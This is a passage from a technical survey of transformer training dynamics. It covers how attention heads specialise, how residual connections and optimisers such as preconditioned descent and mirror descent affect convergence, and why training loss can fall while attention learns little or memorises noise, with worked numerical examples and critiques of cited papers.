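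Sagitova and colleagues prove this logarithmic dependence more generally, for small starting weights and a small average shift. If the average shift is nonzero, so is the gradient along it, and all heads learn it together in a time that does not grow with D. They separate only after a time of order log D. In a simulation with D = 10,000 and stronger signals than in the example above, the heads began to learn the constant direction after about one unit of time and to separate after about ten. An experimenter who stopped after five units would have seen a plateau and two nearly identical heads.

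The downward curvature is proportional to the variance of the shift along each direction, so training learns the directions with the largest variance first. Each later direction can produce another plateau. The heads sometimes divide unevenly between the two signs at first, but in simulations with eight heads, some later switched sign until the split was even. Sagitova and colleagues take this to suggest that multiple heads help training avoid local minima. They support the later stages of this account with simulations and heuristic arguments, not a proof.

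Even after the heads have separated, the limits of the softmax model, rather than optimisation, may keep the loss well above the best possible value. A head that attends to the relevant token when the shift is positive attends to other tokens when it is negative, but its output still counts fully in the average. No choice of weights removes this error when opposite shifts are both common. Sagitova and colleagues reduced it by normalising the attention weights across all heads together, so that a head with low scores contributes little.

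### When more data turn a minimum into a saddle

The amount of data can also decide whether identical heads are at a minimum or a saddle. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, train the same kind of model on N sequences, with a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. Let C be the strength of the downward curvature of the population loss along the strongest hidden direction, and suppose the average shift is zero. When N/D and λ are both large, the data contribute a curvature of about −(N/D)C at zero weights and the penalty contributes +λ. The total is negative only if

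N/D > λ/C.

Zero weights are a local minimum below this threshold, where nothing drives the heads to separate, and a saddle above it. In the two-head example, C is 0.036 (half of 0.072, because the loss here has an extra factor of ½), so separation requires about 28λ sequences per dimension. When training uses a fresh sequence at every step and starts from small weights of typical size η, the plateau lasts about log(√D/η)/C.

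Catteau and colleagues found that training from random starts reached the predicted global minimum on both sides of the threshold, for the regularisation and signal strengths they tested. Heads that remained alike below the threshold were therefore not stuck, because identical heads gave the lowest loss there. Like Duranthon and colleagues, they used L-BFGS and a replica calculation, so the same reservations apply.

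Catteau and colleagues found that, at weak regularisation, there is an intermediate range of N/D where the global minimum has two different heads, but neither has learned the direction that changes sign. The heads differ only because they fit accidental features of the training sequences. This would count as specialisation on a measure of how much the heads' attention patterns differ, although the difference doesn't help with new data.

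The researchers also looked for a threshold in a small version of BERT, a language model with many attention layers that learns to fill in missing words. They trained it five times on each of several dataset sizes and measured how well its best attention head matched the grammatical links between words. The match improved sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. This resembles the solvable model, but it doesn't show which minimum training reached, because they kept the weights with the lowest validation loss from each run instead of training to convergence.

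### A majority vote with ties

A small experiment described in an online forum post illustrates how the labels can affect what training finds. The task, MAJORITY, is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. The model has one attention head, averages the results over all positions and applies a linear classifier. It could solve the task by using uniform attention to calculate the fraction of 1s and checking whether that fraction exceeds ½.

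In all ten runs, training with Adam found another solution, in which equal symbols attend more strongly to each other. Models with one-dimensional embeddings, trained only on strings of length 11, were 100 per cent accurate on strings of length 301. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the same model stayed at chance accuracy, but this result alone doesn't show whether the cause was a trap, a plateau or a poor step size.

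Strings of even length can contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s. MAJORITY is undefined for these ties, and the experiment labeled them 0. Accuracy depended strongly on whether the training data included ties.

| Training strings | Share of ties | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 95.5 |
| Even length, random | about 22% | 70.9 |
| Even length, balanced classes | 0% | 95.8 |
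| Even length, unbalanced classes | 0% | 95.8 |
| Even length, balanced classes | 30% | 54.5 |

The comparison usefully separates the effect of ties from the effects of even length and unbalanced classes. But the accuracies do not establish the post's conclusion that ties prevent training from forming the useful attention pattern, because the model may have learned the labels it was given. With ties labelled 0, the rule becomes "more than half are 1s", and a model can fit it perfectly at a single length with a threshold slightly above ½. For strings of length 12, about 23 per cent of which are ties, any threshold between 6/12 and 7/12 works.

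Such a threshold fails on longer strings because their fractions of 1s usually lie closer to ½. At length 301, a threshold of 6.5/12 would misclassify about 43 per cent of random strings. If the accuracies in the table are for that length, thresholds of about 0.52 and 0.55 would produce the two low values, and both would fit every training label at length 12. The training loss would help distinguish the two explanations. A loss near zero would mean that the model had learned a rule that fits the training data but does not transfer to longer strings, while a high loss would be consistent with a trap or a delay.

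## Which changes make convergence faster or more reliable?

Changing the architecture or the optimiser can prevent some runs from stalling. A residual connection helps when attention gives every token nearly the same output. Preconditioning, which rescales the gradients, helps when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, mainly changes which solution the key–query weights approach.

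### Residual connections and the rank of the attention output

Zhen Qin and co-authors prove a linear rate for one softmax head followed by a feed-forward network in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*. The residual connection around attention gives

Z = Attn(X) + X,

and the model's output is (φ(ZW₁)W₂ + Z)W_U. Here φ is an activation function such as the ReLU, W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward weights, and W_U turns each token's vector into its predictions. The model has no normalisation, and all its weights train under squared loss.

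Let H be the matrix of hidden activations φ(ZW₁) at the start, with one row for each token in the dataset. If the initial loss is small enough, each step of size η satisfies

f_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηα) f_t, with α = σ(H)² σ(W_U)² / 16,

where σ is the smallest singular value of the starting matrix. The argument resembles the one by Song and colleagues for training all the weights, with W₂ in place of the value weights. The gradient for W₂ is HᵀRW_Uᵀ, where R holds the errors, so it is large whenever the errors are large and both singular values are positive. The proof allows each singular value to halve during training, which divides α by 4 × 4 = 16.

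Like the earlier guarantees for arbitrary labels, this one needs a very wide model. H can have full row rank only if the model has at least as many hidden units as the dataset has tokens, which means 100,000 units for 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The number of predictions per token also generally cannot exceed the embedding dimension D, because the outputs for the whole dataset form a matrix of rank at most D. The paper's estimate of α for random weights assumes at least 4D predictions per token, so it cannot hold for general labels.

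Qin and colleagues describe the result as local and leave the choice of starting weights to other work. The permitted initial error, as printed, shrinks to zero as the step size does, but only because the proof replaces a factor of η with its upper limit, 1/α. Keeping the factor removes the problem.

The link to attention comes from following α back to Z. For random Gaussian W₁ and W_U, the estimate makes α proportional to the square of Z's smallest singular value. The largest permitted step size shrinks in proportion to 1/‖Z‖, where ‖Z‖ is the largest singular value. Each step therefore multiplies the loss by about

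1 − c · σ(Z)² / ‖Z‖,

with the smallest σ(Z) and the largest ‖Z‖ over all sequences. The constant c depends on the inputs and the other weights.

When attention is uniform, as it nearly is at a small random initialization, all rows of Attn(X) are equal. The matrix then has rank one, so with two or more tokens its smallest singular value is zero. Without the residual connection, Z equals Attn(X), so the guaranteed progress per step is also zero.

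Take two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let W_V be the identity. Uniform attention gives

Attn(X) = [[½, ½], [½, ½]], with singular values 1 and 0,

and adding the input gives

Z = [[1½, ½], [½, 1½]], with singular values 2 and 1.

Suppose the labels are 1 and 0 and only a linear output layer trains, starting from zero. Without the residual connection, both tokens always get the same prediction. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in one step of size 1 and then stays there. With the residual connection and steps of size ¼, the loss is below 0.001 after ten steps. This example shows that the loss in the rank-one case can fall until the only remaining errors are differences between tokens, whereas Qin and colleagues predict a flat loss curve.

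Adding the input fails to restore the rank for some weights. If W_V is minus the identity in the example, Z becomes [[½, −½], [−½, ½]], which again has rank one. Random weights produce such an exact cancellation with probability zero. Repeated tokens are an exception more likely to matter in practice, because their rows remain identical even with the residual connection.

Qin and colleagues tested the effect using weather records from Jena, Germany. They multiplied the residual connections around attention and around the feed-forward network by a coefficient β. With larger β, training was faster and the ratio σ(Z)²/‖Z‖ was higher at the start. In the two-token example, this ratio is β²/(1 + β).

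| β | Ratio in the two-token example | Ratio on the weather data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.74 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The result agrees with the theory, although β also changed the connection around the feed-forward network, which the ratio does not include. A second experiment is weaker evidence. Qin and colleagues took the first 2, 6 or 10 layers of the language model GPT-2, removed the residual connections from some copies, and trained all the copies to classify sentences by sentiment. The copies with residual connections reached lower training error. But GPT-2 had been pretrained with those connections, so removing them damaged the model before the experiment's training began.

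### Other ways to keep tokens distinct

The softmax responds most strongly to changes in its scores when they are equal, so under uniform attention, unlike under saturation, the key–query weights can in principle restore the rank on their own. In the two-token example, if each token puts weight a on itself, the singular values of Attn(X) are 1 and 2a − 1. Raising a from 0.5 (uniform attention) to 0.9 raises the smaller one from 0 to 0.8.

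From a small start, however, this happens late. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, study a one-layer transformer without residual connections whose weights all start at size ε. The first term in the loss that depends on the weights is of order ε³ and contains only the value and feed-forward weights. Those weights grow first, while the key–query weights hardly move and attention stays almost uniform. In their task each sequence has a single label, so a rank-one output does no harm within a sequence. (The "rank collapse" of their title happens later and concerns the key–query matrices, not the attention output.)

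Stacking layers makes the problem worse. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that in a network of attention layers alone, the differences between tokens can shrink doubly exponentially with depth. The gradient for the query weights then tends to zero, because reweighting identical tokens doesn't change their average. A single layer with distinct input tokens does not have this additional problem.

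Some researchers remove the residual connections and change the attention instead. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) initializes the query and key weights so that their product is close to diagonal, which favours attention from each token to itself, as with a = 0.9 above. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces the softmax layer, on the grounds that softmax transformers seem inherently unstable without residual connections.

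None of these results proves that a residual connection removes spurious minima from a transformer. The closest result is for shallow ReLU networks without attention, where *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trainable linear connection from input to output removes certain spurious minima that can otherwise persist at any width.

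### Why softmax attention can become linear

Goel and colleagues designed their optimiser around a simplification that appears when attention averages over many Gaussian tokens. Their inputs x₁, …, xₙ are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the labels are yᵢ = Φxᵢ plus noise. Each input is one token and attends to all n of them. With value matrix U and merged key–query matrix V, the layer predicts

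x + Uμ(x), where μ(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ exp(xᵀVxⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵀVxⱼ).

For one-dimensional tokens with variance s², the calculation takes two lines. Write a = Vx, so that a token with value x′ has weight proportional to exp(ax′). As n grows, the softmax average approaches the mean of a Gaussian density multiplied by this weight. The exponent of the product is

ax′ − x′²/(2s²) = −(x′ − s²a)²/(2s²) + s²a²/2.

The last term does not depend on x′, so dividing by the sum of the weights removes it. The result is a Gaussian with the same variance, centred at s²a instead of 0. The average is therefore s²Vx, which is linear in the query x. For vectors, the same steps give ΣVᵀx.

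With finitely many tokens, the approximation is accurate only when the scores are small. The softmax average is about as precise as a plain average of n/exp(s²a²) tokens. For n = 500, that is 389 tokens when s|a| = 0.5 and 9 when s|a| = 2. Goel and colleagues therefore hold the key–query matrix at a fixed size relative to the spread of the inputs and let the value matrix grow to compensate.

Substituting the linear average into the squared loss leaves, apart from the unavoidable noise,

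½‖UΣVᵀΣ^(1/2) − X*‖², with X* = (Φ − I)Σ^(1/2).

The identity I appears because the residual connection already predicts x. Now define Ũ = UΣ^(1/2) and Ṽ = Σ^(1/2)VΣ^(1/2). (The published version also multiplies one by a constant and divides the other by it.) The loss becomes

½‖ŨṼᵀ − X*‖².

This is matrix factorisation, the problem of writing a given matrix as a product of two others. The softmax is gone, and the input covariance now affects only the target X*.

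### A saddle at zero and no spurious minimum

In the scalar case the loss is ½(uv − x)² for a target x > 0, and its gradient is

(uv − x) · (v, u).

The gradient is zero only on the curve uv = x, where the loss is zero, and at u = v = 0, where the loss is ½x². Near the origin the loss is about ½x² − xuv, which is lower than at the origin when u and v have the same sign and higher when they have opposite signs. The origin is therefore a saddle, and there is no spurious minimum.

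Half the squared gradient norm equals (u² + v²) times the loss. The PL inequality therefore fails near the origin but holds wherever u² + v² stays above some positive value. Under gradient flow, u + v first grows like exp(xt). Starting from u = v = 0.01 with x = 1, the flow takes about 4.6 units of time to leave the saddle, after which the loss falls exponentially.

The change of coordinates affects how fast small weights grow. Suppose the inputs have standard deviation s in some direction and the layer must multiply that direction by 1 + k. In the original coordinates, the loss is ½(s³uv − ks)² and small weights grow at rate ks⁴, so growth is 10,000 times slower for s = 0.1 than for s = 1. In the new coordinates, the rate is ks, so growth is only ten times slower for s = 0.1 than for s = 1.

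Hera, the simpler of the two algorithms that Goel and colleagues propose, runs gradient descent on Ũ and Ṽ and converts the result back to U and V. For a single layer this amounts to multiplying the gradient for U by the inverse covariance of the tokens, and the gradient for V by the same inverse on both sides, apart from scale factors and a correction that keeps V's size fixed. An optimiser that multiplies gradients by a matrix in this way is said to use a preconditioner. (*Preconditioned Attention* (2026) applies the word to something else, multiplying the attention matrix itself by a diagonal matrix.)

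### The guarantee for Hera-PSD

Goel and colleagues prove nothing about Hera. Their theorem covers Hera-PSD, which restricts the product ŨṼᵀ to the form

B(I + KᵀK)⁻¹Bᵀ

and trains B and K with an added penalty. The penalty keeps the two factors in balance, since a product can stay the same while one factor becomes very large and the other very small. A matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

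With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error on new data after t steps is at most

‖X*‖² exp(−ct) + K_risk D²q/n, with q = 2D² log(2n) + log(16/δ),

where D is the dimension of the tokens and c and K_risk are constants. The theorem covers any number of attention layers trained together, including one, and neither constant gets worse with depth.

The assumptions are much narrower than "linear regression" suggests, because X* must be symmetric and positive definite. If the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, then Φ is symmetric and all its eigenvalues exceed 1. The assumptions therefore allow the layer to learn to double its input, but not to halve or rotate it. In the scalar case, b²/(1 + k²) cannot be negative, so no choice of b and k reaches a negative target.

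The starting weights also use information about the answer. The abstract mentions a small Gaussian start, but the theorem sets every singular value of the last layer's B to √(m/2), where m is a known lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of X*. For one layer, the product therefore starts at about m/4 times the identity, away from the saddle at zero. In an earlier, single-layer version, Goel and colleagues used a spectral initialisation, which places the weights near the global minima with high probability. Neither version proves fast convergence from an ordinary random start.

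The guaranteed convergence is exponential, but the constants are far from practical values. Even for one-dimensional tokens and δ = 0.05, the conditions require at least 24 million examples. In the simplest case, with Σ = 1 and Φ = 2, the published step sizes give c ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound's first term takes about 74 million steps to shrink by a factor of 1,000.

### The forecasting experiment

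Goel and colleagues tested both algorithms on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three equations and chaotic solutions. Each token held five consecutive states, or 15 numbers, and the model was trained to predict the next state. They used 500 training and 500 test examples. The model had three attention layers and a fixed output layer. The other two optimisers were Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

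For each method, the researchers tried 44 settings and chose the one with the lowest validation error. The table gives mean squared errors after 4,096 updates, averaged over five random starts.

| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hera | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Hera-PSD | 0.124 | 0.273 |
| Muon | 0.336 | 1.832 |
| AdamW | 0.711 | 2.222 |
| Ridge regression | 6.950 | 7.989 |

Hera's test error was 98.1 per cent lower than AdamW's and 97.7 per cent lower than Muon's. For Hera-PSD the reductions were 87.7 and 85.1 per cent. Hera was also the most stable in the longer runs. Its training loss did not reach twice the initial value in any of its 50 runs, but this happened in eight of Hera-PSD's runs and six each of AdamW's and Muon's. Hera therefore did better than Hera-PSD on both measures, although only Hera-PSD has a guarantee. However, Hera-PSD ran here without the penalty that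 its theorem requires.

These gains are large, but they come from a single trajectory with strongly correlated inputs, where equalising the covariance should help most. The AdamW and Muon runs used tokens that were centred but not equalised. Running both on equalised tokens would show how much of the gain comes from that transformation and how much from the rest of Hera. The comparison also counts updates rather than computing time, and each Hera update requires computing matrix square roots and differentiating through them.

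### What mirror descent changes

In classification with fixed value weights, the key–query weights grow without limit, in a direction that depends on the optimiser. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the direction of the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries that separates the selected tokens from the others. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) replaces the squares with p-th powers for any p > 1.

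Gradient descent balances a lower loss against the squared distance moved. Mirror descent measures that distance differently. In the version for attention, each weight w with gradient g changes in three steps:

1. Replace w by sign(w)|w|^(p−1).
2. Subtract ηg.
3. Undo the power from the first step.

For p = 2 this is ordinary gradient descent. For other values, a small step changes w by about

−ηg |w|^(2−p) / (p − 1).

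When p is below 2, large weights move faster than small ones, so a few weights come to dominate. When p is above 2, small weights catch up and the matrix's entries become more similar in size.

Suppose two weights a and b must satisfy 2a + b ≥ 1 for attention to select the right token in training. Every p gives a solution that selects this token, but the solutions can select different tokens in a new sequence. The last column shows a − 3b, the first token's attention score minus the second's in one such sequence.

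| p | Solution (a, b) | Lead in the new sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | (0.4998, 0.0005) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.20) | −0.20 |
| 3 | (0.37, 0.26) | −0.41 |

A value of p near 1 suits data where a few features identify the relevant token, and a larger value suits data where the evidence is spread over many features.

Mirror descent can still get caught in the traps described earlier. Julistiono and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, it converges in direction to any locally optimal direction if it starts near that direction with large enough weights. In the planar example with tokens A, B and C, the shortest vector that selects B is (1, 0) for every p, and C is still B's only neighbour, so some starting points still lead to B, the wrong token.

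The proved rates are also slow. After k steps, the error in direction is at most of order log log k / log k for p > 2, (log log k)² / log k for p = 2, and 1/(log k)^(p−1) for p < 2. For p = 1.1, halving the bound means raising the number of steps to the power 1,024. Unlike the faster rate of Vasudeva and colleagues, these bounds do not need nearly orthogonal tokens, and they cover ordinary steps. When the output vector is also trained, Julistiono and colleagues prove convergence only for the lowest-loss weights of each size, not for mirror descent itself.

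In 100 trials on synthetic data with p = 1.75, 2 and 3, training with each p approached the direction predicted for that p and not the directions predicted for the other two. The researchers then trained larger transformers to classify film reviews. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, where a model of size 3 has three layers with three heads each.

| p | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
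| 1.1 | 83.47 | 83.36 | 83.65 |
| 2 (gradient descent) | 81.66 | 81.05 | 82.22 |
| 3 | 82.57 | 82.40 | 81.97 |

With p = 1.1, accuracy was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points higher than with gradient descent. The trained key matrices also had fewer entries of size 0.06 or more (18,206 compared with 27,224). Julistiono and colleagues suggest that this sparsity helps attention pick out the decisive words. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because p = 3 favours less sparse weights and still beat gradient descent at two of the three sizes. They also checked token selection directly on simple reviews written by a language model, and report that p = 1.1 did better overall. It did better on three of the five examples printed in the main text.

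The advantage disappeared on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a vision transformer reached about 82 per cent accuracy with Adam and with each of the four values of p tested. Training with p = 1.1 again produced sparser weights than training with Adam.

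## Why can training loss fall fast while little useful is learned?

A model can fit its training labels through the value or output weights while attention stays close to its random initialization. It can also change its attention a lot but learn to select noise. The training loss may fall at a linear rate in either case, so the loss curve alone isn't enough to detect these failures.

### What a guarantee for all labels leaves open

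Song and colleagues' theorem for frozen attention gives the same rate for randomly shuffled labels as for the true ones, so its guarantee is not evidence that a model has found a rule or that it has memorised the labels. With true labels, the value weights may predict new data well if the fixed attention averages already contain the information the task needs. For example, a uniform average over the words of a film review preserves the share of positive words but loses their order, which may or may not be enough depending on the task.

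### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a general account of training in which the weights hardly move. Let h(w) be the model's outputs at weights w, and let w₀ be the starting weights. The linearised model is

h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀),

where Dh is the matrix of first derivatives. Any smooth model trains like its linearisation for the first few steps. Training is lazy if the two stay close until the end. The model then only reweights a fixed set of features, namely its derivatives at the start, and never learns new ones.

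For squared loss with targets y*, training is lazy if

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where D²h contains the second derivatives. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α, which divides their ratio in κ by α. If the output is zero at the start, the distance to the targets stays the same, so κ shrinks like 1/α. A large α thus makes training lazy because a tiny movement of the weights is enough to reach the targets.

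A head with two tokens shows how this affects attention. The tokens have values v and 0, and z is the first token's attention score minus the second's. The scaled output is α(vσ(z) − ½), which starts at zero because v = 1 and z = 0 initially. If the correct output is 1, gradient flow on v and z ends as follows.

| α | Final attention on the first token | Final value v | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
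| 1 | 0.68 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 1.016 | 0 |

All three runs fit the label exactly, but at α = 100 attention has hardly changed from ½.

Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α² so that training runs at about the same speed for every large α. They prove that if the model has enough weights to fit any small change in its outputs, the error shrinks exponentially while the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The large output matrix W_O in the second theorem of Song and colleagues has the same effect as a large α. Larger starting weights can also make training lazy, as can greater width under common ways of scaling a network.

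Lazy training can also converge quickly to a spurious minimum. Chizat and colleagues prove that when the model has too few weights to match the target, lazy training converges at a linear rate to a local minimum. This minimum need not be global, because a better solution may lie far from the starting weights.

They trained small ReLU networks, without attention, on labels from a three-neuron teacher. In two dimensions, the training loss came close to zero with both small and large starting weights, but the neurons lined up with the teacher's only when the starting weights were small. In 100 dimensions, larger starting weights led to higher test loss.

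On CIFAR-10 images, a widened convolutional network reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training (α = 10⁷). This second experiment is weaker evidence that lazy training fits the data without learning, because the lazy network's training accuracy was only 61.0 per cent. Its linearised problem was so badly conditioned that training only partly fitted the data.

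### When useful features arrive late

Lazy training may be temporary. In grokking, the training loss falls early and the test loss falls much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the model first fits the data with its starting features and learns better ones afterwards. For a quadratic target in D dimensions, the paper's two-layer network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise with its starting features, but only about D with learned features. With a dataset between these sizes, the network can fit the training set long before it predicts well on new data.

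Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the labels matched the initial features. They used the eigenvectors of the initial neural tangent kernel as labels, ranked from largest to smallest eigenvalue. With the first eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, test loss fell late, and with the 100th it never fell.

In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, reducing the output scale α to 0.15 made the delay disappear. Kumar and colleagues took this as evidence that laziness controls grokking there too. But their rule for comparing output scales divides the learning rate by α², which raises it 44-fold in this case. The rule suits gradient descent with squared loss, but the transformer was trained with cross-entropy and AdamW, whose steps barely depend on the scale of the gradient.

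Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, repeated the experiment and found that a larger output scale delayed generalisation when the learning rate was divided by α², but brought it forward when the learning rate was constant. They also found that the features of the training examples kept changing throughout training. The early phase of this transformer's training is therefore probably not lazy, although the lazy account still fits the simpler networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent.

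*Get rich quick* (2024) varied both the size of the embeddings and the output scale in a one-layer transformer. Test accuracy reached 99 per cent soonest when the layers had unbalanced scales. The paper used the same learning-rate rule, so its results for output scale may have the same problem.

A model's features can change during training and still only help it memorise. While training loss was low and test loss was high, Singh and colleagues removed the length of the vectors entering the feed-forward network and kept only their direction. The training loss rose sharply, which shows that the fit depended on length. When they applied layer normalisation to these vectors during training, the model generalised sooner than with any other placement they compared. Normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys had the opposite effect, and the model did not generalise within 10,000 passes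 through the data.

### What frozen attention can still do

If a fast fall in loss can leave the query and key weights almost unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that such a model has learned little. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, provide a test of that inference. They compared a standard transformer of the Llama type with three variants:

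- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key weights at their random starting values and trains everything else.
- MixiT replaces the attention weights with a fixed random matrix, which mixes positions in the same way for every input.
- Frozen-MLP trains attention but keeps the feed-forward networks at their random start.

They tuned the settings separately for each task. The language models had 8 or 12 layers and trained for 40,000 steps. The table shows language-modelling results as log perplexities (the average cross-entropy per token), where lower is better, and all other results as percentage accuracies.

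| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Repeated look-ups in a sequence | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |

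Frozen-QK is competitive at language modelling, but its perplexity (the exponential of the figures in the table) was about 12 per cent higher than the standard model's on FineWeb-Edu and 34 per cent higher on Wikitext. In retrieval, it lost accuracy sooner than the standard model as the number of key–value pairs grew. MixiT did far worse on language, with a perplexity more than 2.5 times the standard model's on both datasets, and it mostly failed at retrieval. It was slightly better than the standard model at judging the sentiment of reviews, which suggests that sentiment depends largely on the words themselves.

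Unlike MixiT, Frozen-QK can still change its attention pattern during training, because attention scores depend on the token vectors as well as the query and key weights. The token vectors change as the embeddings and earlier layers train. In the retrieval task, Frozen-QK formed an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. One layer attended to the previous token, and the next layer used the result to find the right value. The theorem of Song and colleagues also assumes that the token vectors are fixed, so attention in that setting cannot adapt in this way.

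Most of these models have several layers, which limits what they show about a single one. Dong and colleagues do state a theorem for one layer, that with frozen random query and key weights, many heads and a trained feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The theorem is too broad as stated, because the token vectors must also contain position information. If all tokens in a sequence have the same vector, every position receives the same average and so produces the same output. The theorem also does not specify how many heads are needed or show that training finds the weights.

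Dong and colleagues trained small two-layer models to store 262,144 random key–value pairs. As in a test with random labels, the models could succeed only by memorising. The standard model stored all of the pairs, Frozen-QK 69 per cent, MixiT 67 per cent and Frozen-MLP 19 per cent. Frozen-QK had about 66,000 fewer trainable weights than the standard model, but at its rate of 2.25 bits per weight, adding that many would have raised its accuracy only to about 75 per cent. Trained attention therefore helped the model memorise by more than the extra weights explain, so a change in attention is not by itself evidence that a model has learned a general rule.

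### A model that learns to attend to noise

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that attention can move entirely to uninformative tokens while the training loss converges at a linear rate. The model has one softmax attention head, with separate query and key matrices and trained value weights, followed by a fixed output layer, which is the second of the two layers in the title.

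Each input has two tokens in random order. The signal token is yμ, where the label y is 1 or −1 and μ = (1, 0, …, 0). The noise token ξ is unrelated to the label and has s nonzero entries at random positions, each Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A model could classify every input correctly from the first coordinate of the signal token.

Training uses logistic loss and sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. Li and colleagues use sign gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, which divides a running average of each gradient by a running measure of its size. When these averages are very short, Adam's update also reduces to the sign of the gradient.

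The attention score of token a for token b is the sum of (q·a)(k·b) over all matching pairs of rows, with q from the query matrix and k from the key matrix. A run with 20 training examples and 2,000 dimensions went through four stages.

1. **Steps 0 to 2.** The value weights pick up the noise. Each training example's noise token starts to push the output towards that example's label, and this push grows in proportion to the number of steps. The query and key weights stay close to their random start.
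2. **Steps 2 to 10.** More attention to the noise token now lowers the loss, so training raises its score with itself, (q·ξ)(k·ξ). If the two factors have the same sign, both grow. If not, both shrink until the smaller one crosses zero, and then they grow together. The signs agreed in 1,035 of 2,000 cases at the start and in 1,967 at step 10.
3. **Steps 10 to 40.** The noise decides the signs of q·μ and k·μ by majority vote over the training examples. This raises the signal token's score for the noise token and lowers the noise token's score for the signal token. All attention weights are still close to ½.
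4. **Steps 40 to 2,000.** The noise token's attention to the signal token falls exponentially and is near zero by step 150, while the signal token still divides its attention about equally. Saturation then weakens the gradient that had driven the noise terms. Those that disagree with the sign of q·μ reverse, first in the keys and from about step 300 in the queries.

In the theory, the training loss is still of constant size at the end of the fourth stage. It falls exponentially only afterwards, when the noise token has already settled into attending to itself.

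### What the theorem proves

Theorem 3.2 of Li and colleagues states that the training loss falls below any ε > 0 after a number of steps of order

log(1/ε) / (ησs).

This is a linear rate, but the test loss stays above a positive constant, which is 0.1 in the proof. (A model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.693.) For every training example, both tokens eventually put nearly all their attention on the noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, the signal token shifts its attention to the noise only well after the training loss has reached any fixed low level, so an early measurement could miss that shift.

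The test loss stays high because a new noise token most likely shares no coordinates with the training noise. The training noise memorised by the value weights then contributes nothing to the output, and the weights have learned μ too weakly to produce a confident prediction.

However, a model can have high logistic loss and still be accurate. If the correct label leads by a margin of only 0.05 on every new input, accuracy is 100 per cent and the logistic loss is still 0.668. Li and colleagues show in an appendix that accuracy depends on the size of the starting weights. With very small starting weights, the weak signal outweighs the random response to new noise, and almost all predictions are correct. With larger ones, which the theorem's assumptions also allow, the random response dominates and accuracy is close to chance.

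The assumptions also require s to be of order √d/n², for n examples in d dimensions. With 20 examples and s = 80 nonzero noise entries, as in the run above, d would have to be about a billion if the constant factor is 1.

### Comparison with gradient descent and Adam

The first steps of training show why sign gradient descent is prone to memorising noise. All n examples contain the signal, but each noise vector occurs in only one. Under ordinary gradient descent, the value weights' response to the signal therefore grows in proportion to ‖μ‖² = 1, and their response to one example's noise grows in proportion to ‖ξ‖²/n. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the noise rate is no longer divided by n, and the two rates are proportional to the sums of the absolute entries of μ and ξ.

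In the run above, the noise vectors had 80 nonzero entries and a length of about 2. Under gradient descent, the response to the noise would start growing 4/20 = 0.2 times as fast as the response to the signal. Under sign gradient descent, it would grow about 14 times as fast as the response to the signal if the noise vectors shared no coordinates.

The same calculation shows that the theorem does not establish a difference between sign gradient descent and gradient descent. The theorem requires noise vectors whose length is at least of order n², so ‖ξ‖²/n is at least of order n³ and gradient descent would also learn the noise first. The evidence that sign gradient descent is worse comes from experiments with much weaker noise.

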